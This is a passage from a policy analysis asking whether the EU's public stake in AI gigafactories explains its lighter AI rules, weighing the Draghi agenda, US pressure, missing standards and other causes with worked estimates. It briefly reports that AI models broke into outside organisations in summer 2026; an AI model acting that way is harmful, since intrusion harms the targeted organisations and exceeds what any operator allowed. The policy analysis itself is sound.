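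Such accounts would help even without a cap. The AI Office relies largely on developers to report their own training compute, and the open letter on enforcement called for a way to check those figures. Billing records would make this possible for models trained at a gigafactory. But a developer could split a run between several sites or customers to stay under the threshold, so the sites would have to compare their records. The method would also miss models trained elsewhere, which currently include every frontier model.

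The public buyers are well placed to ask for reports on large training runs. They could try to make these reports a condition of the later expansion contracts, although procurement law may limit how far they can change the terms after the tender. No EU institution is known to have proposed such a condition.

### Computing power as a source of influence

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, argues more broadly that investment and strong international rules go together. Its *AI Preparedness* argues that to shape global rules on AI, Europe must be able to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently. CFG chose twenty policies for Europe from more than forty by asking evaluators how well each would work in five possible futures.

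One part of the argument is that a government that cannot test the most capable models has to trust the companies that make them, so it will struggle to say where a limit should be or whether anyone has crossed it. The other part concerns one of the five futures, in which a serious incident leads governments to negotiate safety standards, inspections and perhaps a pause. CFG expects Europe's influence in those talks to depend partly on the technical capacity and investment it can bring, as well as its experience of regulation.

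It therefore recommends a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models and study their safety. Europe would use it to work with countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. CFG also wants Europe to develop ways to verify agreements, for example by tracking chips and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, so that it could broker deals between rivals that do not trust each other.

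A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5%, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. This is more ambitious than it sounds, because the rest of the world is building too. If global capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need

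(0.15 × 4) ÷ 0.05 = 12

times as much as it has now. If it only tripled its capacity, in line with Virkkunen's hopes for data centres, its share would fall to less than 4%.

### Does Europe need gigafactories for this?

The argument about knowledge is right about expertise but weak as a case for gigafactories, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each piece of text. Suppose that the AI Office tested a model that uses 400 billion parameters at a time in 10,000 trials of a million pieces of text each. It would need about

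2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, JUPITER could run the tests in about 14 minutes. Running a model often uses hardware much less efficiently than training it, but even at 4% utilisation the tests would take less than two and a half hours.

Some safety research needs more compute, such as retraining a model to see what it can do without its safeguards. If this took 1% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model, JUPITER would need a little over a day. Europe's existing machines are therefore large enough for most of this work. The AI Office more urgently needs access to the models, which the companies run on their own computers, and a larger evaluation unit. CFG itself lists hiring experts at close to industry salaries among its six most urgent measures.

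The bargaining argument requires large sites, but the planned ones may be too small. At their minimum full size, all seven gigafactories together would have about a third of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. They will also depend on American suppliers. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* mentions that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the consortia, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. The US government could stop those supplies, so the sites would give Europe little bargaining power over it.

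Europe has other sources of influence. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain, but ASML is an important exception, and Aghion and Vestager's group wants willing member states to use it. The EU can also refuse companies access to its market, as the AI Act already allows. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025), an issue paper from another Brussels think tank, advises governments to build their own versions of existing technology only in narrow areas. Among other conditions, foreign alternatives should be demonstrably inadequate, and the project should have a viable business case or need only affordable subsidies. The gigafactories might fail the second condition, given the doubts about demand. CERRE also considers gaining leverage by leading in emerging technologies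 that other countries will come to depend on.

More computing capacity would not necessarily make the EU want stricter limits. The United States has by far the most computing power and refused to sign even the non-binding Paris statement. If every government builds larger sites to strengthen its position before negotiating, all of them will have more to lose from an agreement when talks begin. CFG's argument shows how investment could help the EU get limits if it already wanted them, but not why investment would make it want them.

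Verification is the part of the plan that best avoids this problem. A country does not need the largest computers to show that inspectors can measure training runs without seeing a company's secrets. The EU could test this at its gigafactories, where it will be a major customer and will have officials on each site's governance body. If the test worked, other governments would find it harder to reject a compute cap as unenforceable. The EU would also have accepted inspections at its own sites before asking for them in the United States or China.

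## Other explanations for the EU's change of course

The EU's competitiveness agenda explains its turn towards lighter AI rules better than the gigafactories do. Premise 5, that the public stake caused support for limits to fall, is therefore probably false. The agenda led the Commission to seek more computing power and fewer rules at the same time. Pressure from Washington and delays in technical standards explain much of the rest of the change.

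The AI Act's rules for frontier models are about as strict as before, so there is also less change to explain than premise 5 implies. But the Commission did abandon its liability directive, lawmakers delayed the rules for high-risk uses, and the Paris summit produced none of the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work on. The EU also proposed no new binding limit in 2026, even after AI models had broken into outside organisations.

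### The Draghi report and the competitiveness agenda

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report that von der Leyen had requested, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He blamed much of Europe's slow growth on its weakness in digital technology. One chapter contains both a complaint about frontier rules and a request for public computing power:

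- Among the barriers to innovation, Draghi listed the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models above a compute threshold. He pointed out that some of the best models had already passed it.
- A few pages later, he recommended a significant increase in the computing capacity that EuroHPC's centres devote to training AI. The cost of training a frontier model had doubled or tripled every year, and he warned that it could reach $10 billion by the end of the decade.

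Draghi also suggested that public centres could give small companies computing time in exchange for share options, royalties or dividends. This would have given public bodies a shareholder's interest in the companies' growth. The EU chose instead to be a customer of the gigafactories.

Von der Leyen called the report a true roadmap for action, according to the European Commission (2025). Her new Commission's first act was the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan based on the report. The Compass came out on 29 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit, and promised AI gigafactories and a drive to simplify EU rules.

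The Commission has kept pairing the two. In a February 2026 letter to the heads of government, von der Leyen wrote that simplification was "far from complete" and promised a package on technological sovereignty (De La Feld, 2026, *Competitiveness*). Two months later, the presidents of the Commission, Parliament and Council signed a joint roadmap with one heading for simpler rules and another for AI. Sheil (2026) calculates in *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* that half of the Commission's 423 announced initiatives come under prosperity and competitiveness.

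The link to the AI omnibus is also fairly direct. In *Can Brussels change?*, the law firm Slaughter and May describes the digital simplification package, which included the omnibus, as a response to Draghi's finding that overregulation holds back innovation. Raposo noticed the same language of competitiveness and reduced burdens when Parliament adopted the omnibus.

The weakness of this explanation is that it would lead us to expect more changes than the EU made. Draghi had named the compute threshold as a problem, yet lawmakers didn't change it. A year later, he asked the EU to pause only the rules on high-risk systems. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports that he thought the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. De La Feld also cites an analysis from early 2026 which found that the EU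 had fully implemented only 15% of the measures proposed by Draghi and by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister.

### How one cause can produce both

If the same agenda leads a government to invest in computing and to relax its rules, the two will tend to appear together even if neither affects the other. To take invented numbers, suppose that half of all governments put competitiveness first:

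| Government | Chance that it invests in computing | Chance that it relaxes its AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Puts competitiveness first | 80% | 70% |
| Has other priorities | 20% | 10% |

Suppose also that, within each row, investing has no effect on the rules. Someone who knew only which governments had invested would still find that

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 58%

of the investors had relaxed their rules, compared with 22% of the others. The investment would seem to have more than doubled the chance of deregulation, when it had done nothing. The difference disappears if the observer compares only governments with the same priorities.

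That comparison is hard to make for the EU, because there is only one EU and it has had the same priorities since 2024. But the agenda also affects areas with no computing sites to protect. The Commission has presented 12 omnibus packages, and the latest two would simplify company taxation and the labels on tyres and household appliances. The gigafactories cannot be the reason for changing tyre labels, so the Commission clearly has a general reason to simplify rules. This makes a special explanation for the AI omnibus less necessary, though it doesn't rule one out.

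A closely related possibility is that the Commission relaxed the rules to attract private investors, on whom InvestAI depends for most of its money. In that case, the hope of investment would have affected the rules even without any public money at risk. This explanation is harder to distinguish from the competitiveness agenda, which also aims to attract private investment. However, the companies behind InvestAI wanted a pause that covered general-purpose models, and the Commission refused.

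### Pressure from Washington

The best evidence for American pressure concerns the frontier rules. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in spring 2025 to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Mission called the code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that lawmakers who helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from Donald Trump's administration and American companies.

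The Commission published the code anyway, and the rules took effect on time. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety and security chapter. An AI Office official had said in May that their attitude to the code did not seem to have changed under the new US administration (Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

The trade talks of 2025 are also weak evidence of a concession on AI. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Brussels Signal (2025) warned that this wording could let American officials challenge the AI Act later. But the statement does not mention the AI Act, although it includes specific EU promises on its laws about deforestation, carbon tariffs and companies' sustainability duties.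 According to PYMNTS, the Commission insisted that it had made no commitment on digital regulation.

The EU did say that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the 2025 price implied by MIRI's figures, this would buy

$40 billion ÷ $31,000 ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents,

more than twice the minimum for all seven gigafactories. The US government thus wanted Europe to have both more American chips and fewer rules for American companies, which makes it a second possible common cause. It cannot have caused the original gigafactory plan in this way, however, because the Commission announced that six months before the trade deal.

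American threats have continued, but mostly over the EU's laws on online platforms:

- **July 2026:** Members of Congress asked Trump for a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, he announced an investigation into EU trade practices over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.
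- **October 2026:** Washington repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless Brussels enforced the Digital Markets Act less strictly, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on social media.

These threats do not seem to have made the Commission afraid to enforce the AI Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, a month after Trump announced his investigation, and two American companies received them.

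American pressure may explain the EU's international record better. There is little point in proposing a treaty on frontier AI that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, will refuse to sign, and in Paris it had refused to sign even a non-binding statement. If the Commission reasons this way, its international ambitions depend more on what it expects the United States to do than on its own computing sites.

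### Standards that were not ready

A technical standard tells a company in detail how to meet a legal requirement, such as how to test recruitment software for bias. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the work continued into 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept as compliance with the law's general requirements.

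The original omnibus proposal is good evidence that this was a real concern. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. If the Commission had only wanted a long delay, it would have had no reason to offer an earlier start. Lawmakers later made the latest dates the fixed start dates because companies wanted certainty.

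Missing standards cannot explain the permanent cuts, such as the weaker duty to train staff, or the withdrawal of the liability directive. They also did not make a delay inevitable. Developers of general-purpose models have no official standards either, but their duties began on time because the code of practice took the place of standards. The EU could have written a similar code for high-risk uses, although that code would have had to cover many more products and companies.

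### The Parliament elected in 2024

The elections of June 2024 moved the European Parliament to the right. When the new Parliament first met, the centre-right European People's Party and the three groups to its right had 375 of the 720 seats. The centre-right could therefore pass laws without the centre-left or the liberals, which had not been possible in the previous Parliament. In November 2025 the centre-right used such a majority to support weaker rules on companies' environmental and human rights duties. The Commission may have proposed a more deregulatory omnibus because it expected Parliament to accept one.

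But the AI omnibus did not depend on the right alone. Of the 423 members who voted for it, at least

423 − 375 = 48

must have come from outside those four groups, assuming the groups were still about the same size. Only 57 members voted against it, so most of its critics abstained. The election probably made deregulation easier, but the Commission proposed the omnibus and wanted to go further than Parliament did.

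### Fear of dependence

Europe depends on foreign companies, most of them American, for much of its digital technology. According to Sheil, it relies on providers outside the EU for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. heise online's *Draghi competition report* noted in 2024 that three American companies had about 65% of the cloud computing market. Draghi thought it was too late for Europe to challenge them in the whole market, and wanted it to concentrate on services for customers with special security needs.

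A government that fears losing access to American models has reason to want European ones, and may oppose any limit that takes effect before Europe has caught up. This fear became much more concrete in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. The cutoff may help explain why European leaders at the G7 talked more about access than about limits, but it cannot have caused the omnibus, which the EU had already proposed by then.

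The fear of dependence is one reason for building the gigafactories, but it would exist without them, so it may be another common cause of the investment and the lighter rules. However, it is not clearly a reason to oppose limits. A worldwide cap would restrict American developers most and give Europe time to catch up, so a government worried about falling behind might well support one. The fear of dependence therefore explains the investment better than it explains the lighter rules.

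### Did the opposition come before the money?

In November 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper about foundation models. They backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would at first be no sanctions for breaking the codes.

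The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both trying to build large models. The Commission then suggested a compromise that kept stricter requirements for the most powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The final Act still includes legal duties, fines and the power to withdraw a model, so the three governments did not get what they had asked for.

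The three largest EU countries opposed strict rules for frontier developers 15 months before the Commission launched InvestAI, so InvestAI cannot have caused their opposition. At the time, the only public computing sites were supercomputers for scientists. All three countries have since signed the gigafactory procurement agreement, so their wish for a European AI industry may have led first to the opposition and then to the investment.

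However, the paper supports a broader version of the argument. The governments seem to have resisted frontier rules because they had domestic companies to protect. If a promising start-up could prompt that resistance in 2023, a publicly supported computing site might do the same in 2028.

The tender opened three days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, which shows that the Commission was willing to start enforcing the frontier rules while companies were deciding whether to bid. If it had feared that the rules would deter bidders, it could have asked lawmakers to postpone enforcement in the omnibus, since it already expected to open the tender in 2026 when it proposed the omnibus in November 2025. The timing is almost no evidence about cause, however, because the two dates were unrelated.

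### Which rules did the EU relax?

The EU delayed the high-risk rules but kept the duties for the largest models. If the gigafactories had driven the change, one would expect almost the opposite. The table compares what the EU did with what each possible cause would explain.

| Possible cause | Investment in computing | Delay of high-risk rules | Frontier rules left almost intact |
|---|---|---|---|
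| Competitiveness agenda | Yes | Yes | No, since Draghi criticised the threshold |
| American pressure | Partly, through chip sales | Partly | No |
| Missing standards | No | Yes | Yes, since the code filled the gap |
| Parliament elected in 2024 | No | Partly | No |
| Fear of dependence | Yes | Slightly | Partly, since most of the developers are American |
| Public stake in gigafactories | Not applicable | Hardly | No |

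No single cause explains all three facts, but the competitiveness agenda and the missing standards together do. The agenda explains the investment and the general wish to cut rules, and the missing standards help explain which AI rules lawmakers delayed.

Alarm over the incidents of summer 2026 could not have protected the frontier rules and so hidden an effect of the gigafactories, because Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus before the first of the break-ins became public. Earlier events might have alarmed lawmakers, but nothing in the record suggests that the Commission had planned to weaken the rules and then changed its mind.

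The suspicion does fit the EU's proposed rules on data centre construction. In June 2026 the Commission proposed that governments designate "data centre acceleration zones", where companies could get building permits more quickly, which would directly help large computing sites, including gigafactories. But faster building permits would not give anyone a right to train a model that the AI Act would otherwise keep off the market. So the EU's interest in computing has probably affected its rules on construction, but there is no similar sign of it in its rules on models.

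### Were the 18 participating states softer on the AI Act?

The eighteen states that signed the gigafactory procurement agreement can be compared with the nine that did not. A simple estimate would be

effect of the stake ≈ change in support among signatories − change among the others.

If support for frontier limits fell by three points among the signatories and by two among the others, the stake would account for about one point. The other two points would come from causes that affected every government, such as American pressure. This estimate is valid only if support in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

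The record is too sparse for this. No one appears to have compiled the 27 governments' positions on frontier rules before and after February 2025. Their votes on the omnibus are a poor substitute because it hardly changed those rules, so a government could vote for it and still want strict limits on the largest models.

What is known points weakly in the direction that premise 5 predicts. Five governments stand out for wanting softer rules: France, Germany and Italy in 2023, and Poland and the Czech Republic in 2025. All five later signed the procurement agreement. If they had been a random selection from the 27 states, the chance of this would have been

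(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 11%.

That is too high to mean much, and the selection was not random. Four of the five are among the EU's largest countries. Large countries can more easily afford a gigafactory, and reporters are more likely to cover their views. All five also took their positions before making any binding pledge.

The competitiveness agenda may have moved all 27 governments towards deregulation, in which case a small additional effect in eighteen of them would be very difficult to detect. *EU leaders vow to accelerate single market* (Payne, Blenkinsop and Melander, 2026) reports that the heads of government agreed in February 2026 to cut red tape throughout the EU. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that everyone present had stressed the need to act quickly.

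### What researchers say about investment and regulation

Most of the policy institutes that connect regulation and investment think regulation influences investment, rather than the reverse. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends that the EU repeal the AI Act and start again with narrower rules. Its examples are Scale AI, an American company that chose London over the EU for its European headquarters, and Meta, which withheld a model from the EU. Two companies' decisions are weak evidence for repealing a law, and many other things could have attracted Scale AI to London.

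Guinea and Sharma, in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, criticise Draghi from a similar position for describing both Europe's overregulation and its weak digital sector without connecting them. If they are right that regulation is holding the sector back, a government that wants more investment has a reason to relax its rules before it has spent anything, and the lighter rules would be a way of getting investment rather than a result of it.

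Other groups doubt that deregulation would help. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, finds Draghi's recommendations less convincing than his diagnosis. It objects to his focus on digital industries that make up only 5.5% of the EU's economy, although the rest of the economy uses digital technology too. In July 2025 more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued against reopening or delaying the AI Act. According to Kroet and Genovese, they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

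The Centre for Future Generations sees a positive link because it expects European computing power to give the EU more influence over international rules. Open Future comes closest to the argument about the public stake when it warns that the gigafactories will push Europe towards AI that needs very large sites. But it is concerned with the direction of European AI development and does not show that officials have become less willing to limit frontier models.

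None of these works tests premise 5. Testing it would require evidence of how officials reached their decisions, some of which may be obtainable. EU citizens and residents have a legal right to request documents from the Commission, although it can refuse if disclosure would seriously harm its decision-making. A researcher could ask for DG CONNECT's internal notes on the 10^25 FLOP threshold and on the original omnibus proposal, and check whether they mention the gigafactories.
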